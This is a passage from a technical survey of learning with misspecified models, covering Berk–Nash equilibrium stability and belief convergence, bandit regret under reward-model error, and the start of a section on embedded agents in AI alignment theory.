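Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, found the general condition for this kind of stability. They call an action a *uniformly strict* equilibrium if it is the only optimal choice under every belief over the hypotheses that best fit the action's own results. The right machine is uniformly strict because the hypothesis that best fits its results is 80 per cent, and under that hypothesis it is the better machine. They proved that an action is uniformly strict exactly when it is stable,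 meaning that an agent whose beliefs start close enough to those best-fit hypotheses will settle on the action with a probability as near to one as desired. This holds however patient the agent is.

The left machine fails the test, although the agent may play it forever. Both hypotheses about the right machine fit the left machine's results equally well, and under one of them the right machine is better. Whether the agent stays on the left machine therefore depends on which hypothesis it favours when it starts playing that machine.

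Fudenberg and colleagues also showed that some Berk–Nash equilibria can never be the final outcome. In the fair-coin example, the agent considers only 25 and 75 per cent heads. Before each flip it can bet 1 on either side at even money, or decline and receive 0.1, and it sees every flip. Declining is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because the two hypotheses fit equally well and an even split between them makes both bets worthless. But the agent's belief keeps swinging between the two hypotheses, so the agent always goes back to betting. The agent can settle on an action only if the action is a *uniform* equilibrium. For each best-fit hypothesis, the action must be optimal under some belief over the best-fit hypotheses that make the same predictions as that one about the action's results. Declining fails because the two hypotheses make different predictions about the coin, and either one alone makes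 one of the bets better than declining.

A stronger result holds if the agent thinks its actions have no effect on what it observes. Esponda and Pouzo explain that every uniformly strict equilibrium then has a positive probability of being the final outcome under any prior that covers the whole class. Suppose a manager thinks her staff slack on a fixed share of days, whether or not she checks on them. In fact, they slack on 60 per cent of days when she checks, because they resent it, and on 20 per cent when she trusts them. She prefers to check if she thinks the share is above 40 per cent. Always checking and always trusting are then both uniformly strict equilibria, and how often her staff slack in the first few days can determine which one she settles on for ever.

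These theorems require finitely many actions and outcomes. They also say little about an agent like the price-setter, which never settles on one action.

### Following the frequencies

Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, a paper published in 2021, followed the share of periods in which the agent takes each action. If $\sigma_t$ lists these shares after $t$ periods, then

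$$\sigma_{t+1} = \sigma_t + \frac{1}{t+1}\bigl(\mathbf{1}(a_{t+1}) - \sigma_t\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(a_{t+1})$ has a one for the action just taken and zeros for the rest. Each choice moves the shares slightly towards that action, and the steps shrink as the record grows.

The next choice depends on the agent's belief, which would seem to require tracking the belief as well. Esponda and colleagues avoid this by extending Berk's theorem. After many periods, nearly all of the posterior weight is on hypotheses that fit almost as well as the best ones for the current shares, even if the shares never settle. The shares therefore approximately determine the belief, and the belief determines the next action. Replacing the small steps with continuous motion gives

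$$\dot\sigma \in \Delta F\bigl(\Delta\Theta(\sigma)\bigr) - \sigma.$$

Here $\Theta(\sigma)$ is the set of best-fit hypotheses for the shares $\sigma$, and $\Delta\Theta(\sigma)$ is the set of beliefs over them. $F$ gives the actions that are optimal under those beliefs, and the outer $\Delta$ allows any mixture of these actions. The shares always move towards whatever looks best given the evidence those shares produce. The formula is a *differential inclusion* rather than a differential equation because an indifferent agent could move in several directions. Over any fixed stretch of time, measured on a logarithmic clock, the actual shares eventually stay very close to some solution of it.

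For the price-setter, let $\sigma$ be the share of periods at the price of 10. This share changes at rate $1-\sigma$ when it is below 1/36 and $-\sigma$ when it is above. Every path therefore leads to 1/36, and Esponda and Pouzo conclude that the share converges to it with probability one. After 100 periods at a price of 2, about three periods at 10 bring the share up to 1/36, whereas after 100 periods at 10, it takes 3,500 periods at 2 to bring it down to 1/36.

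Even the action frequencies may never settle. Esponda and colleagues prove this with an abstract three-action example, and a game of rock, paper, scissors shows how it can happen. Suppose a player's opponent somehow always shows the same sign as the player, so every round is a draw. The player thinks the opponent shows each sign with a fixed probability. A win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −2.

The best-fit hypothesis is that the opponent's probabilities equal the player's own past shares. After showing mostly rock, the player expects rock and shows paper. As paper accumulates, the player switches to scissors, and later back to rock. Near the cycle that the inclusion predicts, each run of one sign lasts about as long as all the play before it, so every run roughly doubles the total length of play. The share of each sign swings between one-seventh and four-sevenths forever. Showing each sign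 a third of the time is an equilibrium, but any small departure from it grows.

This kind of cycle cannot occur when a single number between 0 and 1 labels the hypotheses, because the best fit can then only move up or down. Esponda and colleagues prove that belief in this case converges with probability one if each mix of actions has a unique, sharply defined best fit and there are finitely many equilibrium beliefs.

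The manager has a third, unstable equilibrium, in which she checks on half of all days, sees slacking on 40 per cent of them and is indifferent. If she checks slightly more often than that, she wants to check even more, so she should not end up there. But staying at one half for ever also solves the inclusion, so the approximation alone can't exclude it. Esponda and colleagues needed a separate argument to show that the shares converge to such "repelling" equilibria with probability zero. The inclusion can also be hard to solve when there are many actions or the hypotheses have many parameters.

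### Following the beliefs

Doob's martingale argument averages over the agent's own probabilities instead of the true ones, so it doesn't apply to a misspecified agent. In *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (2020, journal version 2023), Frick, Iijima and Ishii found a way to use martingales under the true probabilities.

In the slot machine example, the worse hypothesis puts the win rate at 20 per cent and the better one puts it at 80 per cent. A win divides the odds on the worse hypothesis against the better one by four, and a loss multiplies them by four. With a true win rate of 70 per cent, the average factor is 0.7 × 1/4 + 0.3 × 4, or 1.375. The odds therefore rise on average, although they shrink in a typical run, because a few unlucky runs push them extremely high. The square root of the odds falls on average, since its average factor is 0.7 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 2, or 0.95.

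A quantity that never rises on average is a *supermartingale*. If it is also never negative, it converges with probability one, and the chance that it ever grows to $k$ times its starting value is at most $1/k$. If the odds start at 1 to 64, their square root starts at 1/8 and must grow eightfold for the odds to reach 1 to 1. The probability of this is therefore at most 1/8, and the exact figure was 8 per cent.

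In general, Frick and colleagues look for a power $q > 0$ such that

$$\sum_y Q(y \mid a)\left(\frac{Q_{\theta'}(y \mid a)}{Q_\theta(y \mid a)}\right)^{q} \le 1.$$

If $\theta$ fits the results of action $a$ strictly better than $\theta'$, a small enough $q$ always works. Tempering relies on the same calculation. Near-certainty of $\theta$ tends to last if one $q$ works strictly against every rival hypothesis and for all the actions the agent would take when nearly, but not completely, certain of $\theta$. If instead some rival beats $\theta$ in this way at all of those actions, belief is sure to move away from $\theta$.

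The method allows a continuum of actions, as long as the agent's choice varies continuously with its belief when the agent is nearly certain. Its main results assume finitely many hypotheses, though some extend to infinitely many.

### How a tiny error can prevent learning

The words "nearly, but not completely" matter in an example from Frick and colleagues, which Esponda and Pouzo present in a simple form. A person wants to learn her ability, which is either low (0.2) or high (0.6). Each period she chooses an effort $a$ and succeeds with probability $a$ times her ability, plus a base rate. She puts in less effort as she becomes more certain, because there is less left to learn, and none once she is completely certain.

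Suppose her ability is low and the base rate is 30 per cent, but she is sure that it is 29.

| Effort | True chance of success | Predicted if ability is low | Predicted if ability is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40.0% | 39.0% | 59.0% |
| 0.1 | 32.0% | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| 0.025 | 30.5% | 29.5% | 30.5% |
| 0.01 | 30.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% |

At an effort of 0.1 or more, the evidence correctly favours low ability. As she becomes convinced of this, her effort falls. Below about 0.05, the evidence starts to favour high ability, because she succeeds slightly more often than she expects and can explain this only by high ability under her model. Her belief in low ability therefore can't last. Her effort is also small when she is nearly certain that her ability is high, so the extra successes keep confirming that belief. If her ability really is high, the evidence favours that at every effort. She therefore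 ends up believing that her ability is high whether or not it is. Frick and colleagues prove the same for longer lists of possible abilities, where belief converges to the highest.

Reducing the error doesn't help, because if she believes the base rate is 29.9 per cent, the evidence still reverses, at efforts a tenth as large. With no error, low ability would fit better at every positive effort. The Berk–Nash definition doesn't distinguish a small error from none, since certainty of either ability leads to no effort, and without effort both hypotheses fit equally well.

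The result covers only the limit, not how long she takes to reach it. When she is undecided she tries harder, and the evidence then tends to move her toward the truth, so it may take a long run of luck before she settles on a belief in high ability. The failure also depends on her effort falling almost to zero. If her effort had to stay at or above 0.1, she would learn the truth despite her mistake about the base rate. Forced experiments would therefore correct her beliefs, although they didn't correct the price-setter's.

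Learning can be similarly fragile when two people learn together. Esponda and Pouzo describe work by Takeshi Murooka and Yuichi Yamamoto on two players who try to learn an unknown quantity from a shared result. Neither sees the other's action, so each interprets the result using a calculation of what the other would do in equilibrium. If the players are even slightly wrong about another feature of the game, their beliefs about the quantity can have zero probability of staying close to the truth.

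### Deleting actions that no evidence supports

Proving convergence can be hard, so Esponda and Pouzo (2025), in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, proposed a way to narrow down long-run behaviour without first showing that it settles. Start with all the actions. Delete any that isn't optimal under some belief the agent could learn by using only the actions that remain, and repeat until there is nothing more to delete. For a set of actions $A$, one round keeps

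$$\Gamma(A) = \{a \in A : a \in F(\mu) \text{ for some } \sigma \in \Delta A \text{ and } \mu \in \Delta\Theta(\sigma)\}.$$

They prove that, with probability one, every action the agent takes infinitely often survives. If only one action survives, behaviour must converge to it.

Suppose the overconfident worker can choose any effort from 0 to 2. After a long run at effort $a$, the worker infers a return of $(1+a)/(2+a)$ and chooses an effort equal to it. After a mixture of efforts, the worker infers a return between those they would infer from each effort alone.

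| Round | Efforts that survive |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.600 to 0.636 |
| 3 | 0.615 to 0.621 |

The range shrinks to 0.618, the equilibrium effort, so the worker's effort converges to it from any starting belief about the return. Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack had already proved convergence in 2018, but their argument relied on special features of their model.

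In other cases, such as the price-setter's, the method can reveal little. After a long run at either price, the other looks better, so the method rules out neither and does not point to a share of 1/36.

Berk–Nash rationalizability also applies to games. When the players' models are correct, it is at least as strict as ordinary (correlated) rationalizability, which deletes actions that aren't optimal under any belief about the other players' surviving actions. With two players, the two concepts are equivalent. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies Berk–Nash rationalizability to language models.

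### Patience

A patient agent has a reason to experiment, and experimenting can correct a false belief like the driver's about the back road. But if the agent's hypotheses leave out the true environment, patience can keep the agent experimenting forever.

An example from an earlier draft by Esponda and colleagues shows both outcomes. Each day an agent guesses which of two lights, A or B, will come on. A correct guess pays 1 and a wrong one pays nothing. The agent can also decline to guess and receive 0.55, but then it doesn't see the lights. It thinks B comes on either 25 or 75 per cent of the time. In fact, the light that comes on is always the one the agent didn't guess.

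Suppose the agent cares only about today and gives the 75 per cent hypothesis a weight of 0.30. It guesses A, sees B, and raises the weight to 0.56. Its better guess is now worth 0.53, so it declines from then on. If the agent starts at 0.35 instead, seeing B raises the weight to 0.62, and guessing B seems worth 0.56. It guesses B, sees A, and returns to 0.35, so it alternates between the two guesses for ever and never wins. No single belief makes both guesses better than declining, so this behaviour isn't a Berk–Nash equilibrium, even though its frequencies are steady. Esponda and Pouzo call it a *generalized* equilibrium, in which different beliefs may support different actions.

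The agent that starts at 0.30 never declines if it values each day at more than 40 per cent of the day before. When it is undecided, a guess is worth 0.50 today, only 0.05 less than declining. The agent also expects the result to improve its later guesses, since whichever light comes on will then seem to have a 62.5 per cent chance every day. Because it believes that one of its hypotheses is true, it expects a few more guesses to reveal which. But each day's evidence cancels the previous day's, and the agent earns nothing, while its short-sighted counterpart earns 0.55 a day from the second day on.

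Drew Fudenberg, Gleb Romanyuk and Philipp Strack had proved a result of this kind in 2017, for an agent with two hypotheses that learns continuously from noisy payoffs. When one action is safe but uninformative, a sufficiently patient agent never settles, while an impatient one ends up taking the safe action. The impatient agent's prior doesn't matter, because evidence arrives in tiny amounts and its belief can't jump over the range where the safe action looks best.

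A larger class of hypotheses removes the problem in the lights example, even if it still leaves out the truth. If the agent allows every rate from 25 to 75 per cent, it would learn from alternating guesses that B comes on half the time, and declining would then be the better choice. Esponda and colleagues show that declining is then the only equilibrium, however patient the agent is.

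## Regret of bandit algorithms with a wrong reward model (2017–2026)

A Berk–Nash equilibrium describes where a misspecified agent's behaviour can settle, but not how its loss depends on how wrong its model is. Computer scientists have studied that question mainly in *bandit* problems. In each round, a learner chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Its regret over $n$ rounds is the gap between its total reward and the expected total reward of always choosing the best arm.

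A learner with thousands of arms can't try each of them often enough to learn its value separately. A *linear* reward model therefore describes each arm $a$ by a list of $d$ numbers, its features $x_a$, and assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them, $\theta \cdot x_a$. The weights $\theta$ are unknown but the same for every arm, so each reward carries information about all the arms. If the true expected rewards are $\mu_a$, the *misspecification level* is the largest error that the best choice of weights makes on any arm:

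$$\varepsilon = \min_\theta \max_a \left|\mu_a - \theta \cdot x_a\right|.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is zero, good algorithms have regret of about $d\sqrt{n}$, however many arms there are. An algorithm that ignores the features has regret of about $\sqrt{Nn}$ with $N$ arms. (These figures, like most in bandit theory, leave out constants and logarithms.) Both grow more slowly than $n$, so the average loss per round goes to zero. With *linear* regret, which grows in proportion to $n$, the average loss per round stays above zero.

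### A lock-in with two arms

Suppose a shop sends each customer either one or two emails a week. It believes that weekly sales per customer are $\theta$ times the number of emails, with $\theta$ positive. In fact, one email leads to sales of 1, while two annoy the customer and lead to sales of 0.5. The best compromise is $\theta = 0.5$, which is wrong by 0.5 on both arms, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.5.

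Two emails look better than one under every positive $\theta$. The shop sends two, sees sales of 0.5, and concludes that $\theta$ is 0.25. That value predicts the sales exactly, so the shop has no reason to doubt its model. It keeps sending two emails and loses $\varepsilon = 0.5$ every week.

| Data the shop has | Fitted θ | Predicted sales, one email | Predicted sales, two emails |
|---|---|---|---|
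| Only from two emails | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Half from each | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Only from one email | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *Truth* | | *1* | *0.5* |

The shop's belief is self-confirming, like that of the driver who never tries the back road, but experiments would not correct it. Even if the shop had to send exactly one email in alternate weeks, it would still rank sending two as the best option.

Thompson sampling helped learners with dogmatic priors by acting on random draws from the posterior, but it does no better here. Under every $\theta$ it could draw, predicted sales are higher with two emails than with one, so it never sends just one. A shop that ignored the features and kept a separate sales average for each option would soon find the better one.

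### Optimistic algorithms

The standard linear bandit algorithm, which some papers call LinUCB and others OFUL, is *optimistic*. It keeps a set of weight vectors consistent with the data so far and chooses the arm with the highest reward predicted by any of them. The chosen arm either gives a high reward or gives a lower one than predicted, which shrinks the set.

Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, showed that LinUCB can have linear regret with just two arms, again with features 1 and 2. In their example $\theta$ may be negative and the learner gets stuck on the arm with feature 1. Their proof assumes that LinUCB happens to play this arm almost exclusively at first, but in some cases it gets stuck even without this assumption. Suppose the true rewards are −1 for the arm with feature 1 and −0.5 for the arm with feature 2. LinUCB starts with the second arm,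 since $\theta$ might be positive, and its losses there imply a $\theta$ of about −0.25. The first arm should then lose only 0.25 a round, so LinUCB switches to it. It actually loses 1 a round, which moves the estimate of $\theta$ towards −1. Under that estimate the second arm would lose 2 a round, so LinUCB never goes back.

A more general theorem in the same paper covers every algorithm whose regret is about $d\sqrt{n}$ on all truly linear problems. Each such algorithm has linear regret on some problem in which the reward of a single arm departs from the linear model. For example, suppose an algorithm tries inferior arms 5,000 times in total on a linear problem with a million rounds and 1,000 inferior arms. At least one of those arms gets no more than five tries on average. If that arm's reward is raised to make it the best and rewards are noisy, there is a fixed chance that its few tries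 turn out just as they would have before the change. The algorithm then makes the same choices as before and misses the best arm in nearly every round. It fails because it rules out arms it has hardly tried, which is also how it learns quickly on linear problems.

Ghosh and colleagues proposed testing the linear model before relying on it. Their algorithm tries $d + 1$ arms several times each, fits the weights to the first $d$, and checks whether those weights predict the reward of the remaining arm. If they do, it runs LinUCB. Otherwise, it runs an algorithm that ignores the features. The email shop would fit the weight using one email, predict a reward of 2 for two emails, observe 0.5, and drop the model. The test works when most arms depart from the linear pattern, but it will probably miss a single odd arm among thousands.

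The algorithm was also tested on search results rated by Yahoo users, grouped into 500 arms with 50 features. The average reward was 1.13, and the best linear fit was off by 0.15 on average and by up to 0.67. When the algorithm tried each of the 51 test arms 70 times, which took 3,570 rounds, it correctly rejected the linear model. With only 10 tries per arm, it kept the linear model and had the same high regret as LinUCB.

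### Why a small error grows with the number of features

The errors in these examples are large. When there are many features, even a model accurate to within a small $\varepsilon$ on every arm does not always lead the learner to an arm within about $\varepsilon$ of the best.

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) discovered the problem in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They studied an agent that makes $H$ two-way choices in a row and ends in one of a huge number of final states, only one of which pays a reward. The agent has $d$ features from which a linear model can predict the value of every choice to within $\delta$. To find a good policy, it may still need a number of attempts at least on the order of the smaller of $2^H$ and $e^{d\delta^2/16}$. This holds even if the agent knows exactly where each choice leads, so the difficulty doesn't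 come from exploring an unknown world.

*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) adapted the argument to bandits. It relies on the fact that although at most $d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, the number that can be *nearly* perpendicular grows exponentially with $d$. For a small $\tau$, each of $k$ arms can be given a feature vector of length 1 so that the dot product $x_a \cdot x_b$ of any two different arms is between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, whenever $d$ is at least $8\ln(k)/\tau^2$.

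Now let one secret arm pay $\delta$ and all the others pay nothing. Setting the weights to $\delta$ times the secret arm's features predicts its reward exactly, and predicts at most $\delta\tau$ in size for every other arm. The linear model is therefore accurate to within $\varepsilon = \delta\tau$, whichever arm is the secret one. But each wrong arm pays exactly zero, so a failed try rules out only the arm just tried. The learner has to go through about half of the arms on average, and until it finds the secret one it loses

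$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\tau} \approx \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{d}{8 \ln k}}$$

in every round. For example, with a million arms and about 11,000 features, a model that is never wrong by more than 0.1 can hide a reward of 1, and the learner needs about half a million tries to find it.

If there are enough arms, the number of tries needed to get within $\delta$ of the best reward is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{(d-1)\,\varepsilon^2/(8\delta^2)}$$

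for some sets of features. With 1,001 features, getting within $2\varepsilon$ can take about 19 trillion tries. For $10\varepsilon$ the formula gives a minimum of only about two, so the obstacle has gone. A learner that won't try very many arms must therefore accept a loss of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$.

The bound describes the worst case, since some sets of features are harmless. But harmful sets aren't rare, because directions drawn at random in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. Du and colleagues note that almost all features make the problem they study hard.

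Ordinary prediction from examples doesn't have this difficulty. A forecaster that fits a linear model to $n$ random examples has an average squared error of about $d/n + \varepsilon^2$ on new examples from the same source, and the $\varepsilon^2$ isn't multiplied by $d$. An error on one arm in a million hardly changes that average, but a bandit learner is looking for the single best arm, and its regret is large if the model is wrong about that arm.

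### An algorithm that meets the barrier

A learner must choose carefully which arms to learn from to keep its loss to about $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. Suppose there is one feature, with value 0.1 for the first arm and 1 for the second. If the learner estimates the weight from the first arm, an error of $\varepsilon$ in that arm's reward becomes an error of $10\varepsilon$ in its prediction for the second, but if it estimates the weight from the second arm, the same error becomes only $0.1\varepsilon$ in its prediction for the first.

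With several features, let $\rho(a)$ be the share of tries that go to arm $a$, and let $G = \sum_a \rho(a)\,x_a x_a^\top$. If $\Delta_a$ is the linear model's error on arm $a$ and there is no noise, the least-squares estimate $\hat\theta$ predicts the reward of any arm $b$ with an extra error of

$$\left|x_b \cdot (\hat\theta - \theta)\right| = \left|\sum_a \rho(a)\,\Delta_a\, x_b^\top G^{-1} x_a\right| \le \varepsilon\sqrt{x_b^\top G^{-1} x_b}.$$

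The inequality holds because no $\Delta_a$ is larger than $\varepsilon$ and an average is never larger than the root of the average square. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some choice of shares brings the largest value of $x_b^\top G^{-1} x_b$ over all the arms down to $d$, the minimum possible. Lattimore and colleagues use shares that let this maximum be as high as $2d$ but involve only about $4d \ln\ln d + 16$ arms. The arm with the highest prediction is then at most $2\varepsilon(1 + \sqrt{2d})$ worse than the best. With $d = 1{,}001$ features, about 7,800 tries are enough to get within $92\varepsilon$, however many arms there are.

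Their bandit algorithm, *phased elimination*, repeats this with noisy rewards:

1. Find suitable shares for the arms that are still in play.
2. Try those arms about $m$ times in total, in proportion to their shares.
3. Fit the weights to the results of this phase by least squares.
4. Drop every arm whose predicted reward is below the highest by more than a margin proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$, which allows for noise.
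5. Double $m$ and start again.

The regret is at most about $d\sqrt{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,n$, with each term multiplied by a logarithmic factor in $n$. The second term has this factor because the margin does not account for $\varepsilon$, so the algorithm may drop the best remaining arm in any phase, each time keeping one that is worse by up to order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. A learner that knows $\varepsilon$ can remove the factor from the second term by widening the margin.

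The second term grows in proportion to $n$, so it eventually dominates. The table shows the average loss per round that the two guarantees allow with 10,000 arms, 10 features and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Rounds | Linear model | Ignoring the features |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.132 | 1.000 |
| 100,000 | 0.063 | 0.316 |
| 1 million | 0.042 | 0.100 |
| 10 million | 0.035 | 0.032 |
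| 100 million | 0.033 | 0.010 |

The slightly wrong model helps a lot for the first million rounds. After about ten million, a learner would do better to drop it and treat the arms separately.

Phased elimination limits the damage from a wrong model but doesn't detect that the model is wrong. In the email example, it would learn only from sending two emails, the option with the larger feature, and would soon drop the other option permanently. Its loss of 0.5 a week is within the guarantee, because $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 1.

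Long-term planning magnifies the error further. For an agent that discounts each future step by a factor $\gamma$ and has a simulator to practise on, Lattimore and colleagues prove that the loss is at most of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}/(1-\gamma)^2$. They believe the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$, can't be improved.

### When the arms change and the error is unknown

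A news site chooses among different articles for each visitor, so the available features change from round to round. Phased elimination is hard to apply to such *contextual* bandits because there is no fixed list of arms to shorten. LinUCB can be applied, but Lattimore and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$ can make it fail.

In one example, the true weights are ½ and −½. For the first half of the rounds, the learner has only one arm, with features $(\varepsilon, 0)$ in odd rounds and $(0, \varepsilon)$ in even rounds. With the true weights, the linear model predicts rewards of $\varepsilon/2$ and $-\varepsilon/2$, but the actual rewards are $-\varepsilon/2$ and $\varepsilon/2$, so the model is off by exactly $\varepsilon$. The learner's estimate of the weights therefore approaches −½ and ½. In the second half, it can choose between an arm with features $(2, 1)$, which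 has a reward of ½, and one with features $(0, 0)$, which has a reward of 0. It estimates the first arm's reward at −½, so it chooses the second, which gives no information about the weights. If the first half was long enough for the learner to become confident, it incurs regret of ½ in every remaining round.

Making the algorithm more optimistic fixes this. The algorithm increases each arm's score by the largest amount that past errors of size $\varepsilon$ could have shifted the prediction. For the arm with features $(2, 1)$, that amount is about 3, so the learner tries the arm and discovers its value. The regret is then again about $d\sqrt{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,n$, but the learner has to know $\varepsilon$, which it can't easily estimate without knowing the true rewards.

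Foster, Gentile and colleagues removed this requirement in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021). They run several copies of an algorithm that chooses arms at random, favouring those with higher predicted rewards. Each copy assumes a different $\varepsilon$, and copies that assume a larger one try unpromising arms more often. For a million rounds there are 13 copies, with values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.37 down to about 0.000002. In each round a master algorithm picks one copy to follow, and it learns from the rewards which copy does best.

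A copy that the master rarely picks gets little data, so it may do badly and continue to be picked rarely. Foster and colleagues use a master whose regret guarantee improves when it has rarely picked the best copy, which offsets that copy's slower learning. Choosing among bandit algorithms this way usually requires knowing in advance how well the best one can do. It works here without that knowledge because having less data increases the regret from learning the weights but not the $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ term.

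Their guarantee matches the earlier one up to logarithmic factors, except that it replaces $\varepsilon$ with the root-mean-square over the rounds of the largest error on any arm then available. If the model is wrong by 0.2 in one round out of 100 and exact in the others, this average is 0.02. Other papers use even weaker measures of error. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2021) gives a simple two-arm problem in which misspecification causes FALCON+, an algorithm of a different design, to fail, and then proposes an algorithm that adapts to misspecification.

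All these results compare the learner with the best possible choices. An older line of work makes no assumption about the rewards, but compares the learner only with the best policy in its own class. The email shop has no regret by that standard, since every policy in its class sends two emails.

### Smooth rewards

Linear models suit some problems badly. For instance, the best dose of a drug may lie in the middle of the range, which a model linear in the dose cannot represent. *Kernel* methods assume only that similar arms have similar rewards. They usually use a Gaussian process, a Bayesian prior over functions. The hypothesis class contains every function whose roughness, as measured by the kernel, is at most some number $B$.

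Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, let the true reward function differ from some member of this class by up to $\varepsilon$ at every arm. For a known $\varepsilon$, they give an optimistic algorithm with a regret of order

$$B\sqrt{\gamma_n n} + \gamma_n\sqrt{n} + \varepsilon n\sqrt{\gamma_n}.$$

Here $\gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ noisy rewards can provide about the function, and it takes the place of the number of features. It usually grows with $n$, though more slowly than $n$, so the bound on the loss per round from misspecification can grow too. A second algorithm does about as well without knowing $\varepsilon$. It works in phases, trying the arms whose rewards are most uncertain and discarding poor ones. In general, no algorithm can avoid regret of order $\varepsilon n$.

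With a kernel, the modeller has some control over $\varepsilon$. For universal kernels, any continuous reward function is within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the class if $B$ is large enough. A larger $B$ slows learning, as the first term of the bound shows, so the modeller can reduce the permanent loss by accepting a larger temporary one. But the algorithms require $B$ as an input, and the modeller can't be sure how large it must be without knowing the true function.

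### Errors that shrink near the best arm

An error of 0.1 on a terrible arm is harmless if the arm still looks terrible, yet $\varepsilon$ counts it in full. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, instead let the permitted error grow with an arm's shortfall from the best. Their condition is that some linear model $f$ satisfies

$$\left|f(a) - \mu_a\right| \le \rho\,(\mu^* - \mu_a) \quad \text{for every arm } a,$$

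where $\mu^*$ is the best expected reward and $\rho$ is less than 1. If $\rho$ is 0.5 and three arms are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, the model may be wrong by 0, 0.05 and 0.5 respectively. It must be exactly right about the best arm, and it can't rank any other arm above it.

Under this condition, ordinary LinUCB has a regret of about $\sqrt{n}/(1-\rho)$ for a fixed number of features, so its average regret per round goes to zero even though the model is wrong. If an arm is worse than the best by $r$, it is worse by at least $(1-\rho)r$ under the linear model, so the best arm under the model is also the truly best arm. The errors in the learner's data also shrink as it chooses better arms.

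The theorem requires $\rho$ to be very small. Its upper limit on $\rho$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$ for $n$ rounds, divided by eight times the number of features. With 10 features, a trillion rounds and the other constants set to 1, $\rho$ must be below about 0.0025. The model's prediction for an arm that is worse than the best by 1 may then be off by only about 0.0025. Liu and colleagues infer that LinUCB tolerates a roughly constant level of error in practice, because $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$ is still 0.19 for a trillion rounds, but that figure leaves out the division by the number of features. They conjecture that a different algorithm could handle any $\rho$ below 1. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) continues this work and again shows that LinUCB's average regret vanishes under a similar condition.

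The condition excludes the email shop's problem. Any model that satisfies it ranks the best arm first, but the shop's model doesn't rank one email above two for any positive $\theta$.

### A wrong prior is a milder fault

A learner whose hypotheses include the truth can still start with badly chosen weights on them. Suppose the email shop has two hypotheses, and sales don't vary by chance. The true hypothesis, which the shop gives a weight of 1 per cent, is that one email brings sales of 1 and two emails bring 0.5. The other, with a weight of 99 per cent, is that one email brings 0.25 and two bring 0.5.

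Both hypotheses predict the same sales from two emails, so the shop learns nothing by sending two. If it cares only about next week's sales, it never sends just one, because it expects about 0.26 from one email, less than from two. With Thompson sampling, it draws the true hypothesis in one week out of 100 on average. The first time it does so, it sends one email, sells 1, and knows which hypothesis is true. By then it has lost about 50 in total. If the true hypothesis had started at one in a million, the loss would be about 500,000. Under Thompson sampling, the loss grows without limit only if the true hypothesis starts with a weight of zero.

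*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) gives a general bound on how much a wrong prior changes the expected total reward of Thompson sampling. Over $H$ rounds, the change is at most about $H^2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the *total-variation distance* between the learner's prior and the right one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two priors give to the same event. Here $\epsilon$ does not measure the error of a reward model.

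If the reward in each round is at most 1, this bound is informative only when the number of rounds $H$ is below about $1/\epsilon$. At a distance of $\epsilon = 0.001$, the loss is at most about 0.1 out of a possible 10 over 10 rounds, and 10 out of 100 over 100 rounds. By 1,000 rounds, the bound is at least as large as the maximum total reward. The bound therefore suits *meta-learning*, the setting named in the title, in which a learner faces many short tasks and estimates its prior from the earlier ones. It also holds for a wider family of Bayesian algorithms and for problems in which actions change a hidden state.

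## Why alignment theorists stopped assuming the truth is in the class (2015–2026)

The designer of a bandit algorithm can often reduce the misspecification level by choosing better features. In the mid-2010s, some AI alignment researchers began to argue that a general-purpose agent in the real world can't escape misspecification this way, because the world it has to learn about includes the agent itself. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) made this the first topic in a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. Solomonoff had defined the problem of learning a computable environment from outside it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equally exact definition of the problem for an agent computed by its own environment, and they knew of none.

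### An agent smaller than its world

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, gave a clear early version of the argument, and Demski and Garrabrant later extended it. It has three premises:

1. The agent is part of its world, so whatever computes the world also computes the agent.
2. To update, a Bayesian agent has to calculate the probability that each hypothesis gives to each observation. It therefore does more computation than any single hypothesis requires.
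3. The usual guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses is the true environment.

The conclusion is that every hypothesis the agent can work with is too small to be the true world, so the guarantees don't apply.

Suppose an agent considers 1,000 programs and runs each for a million steps between observations. Its hypotheses then cover only worlds that need at most a million steps. But the agent needs a billion steps to run all the programs, and a world that contains the agent needs at least as many. Soares remarks that such an agent gives zero probability to its own existence. Raising the limit to a billion steps per program doesn't help, because the agent would then need a trillion.

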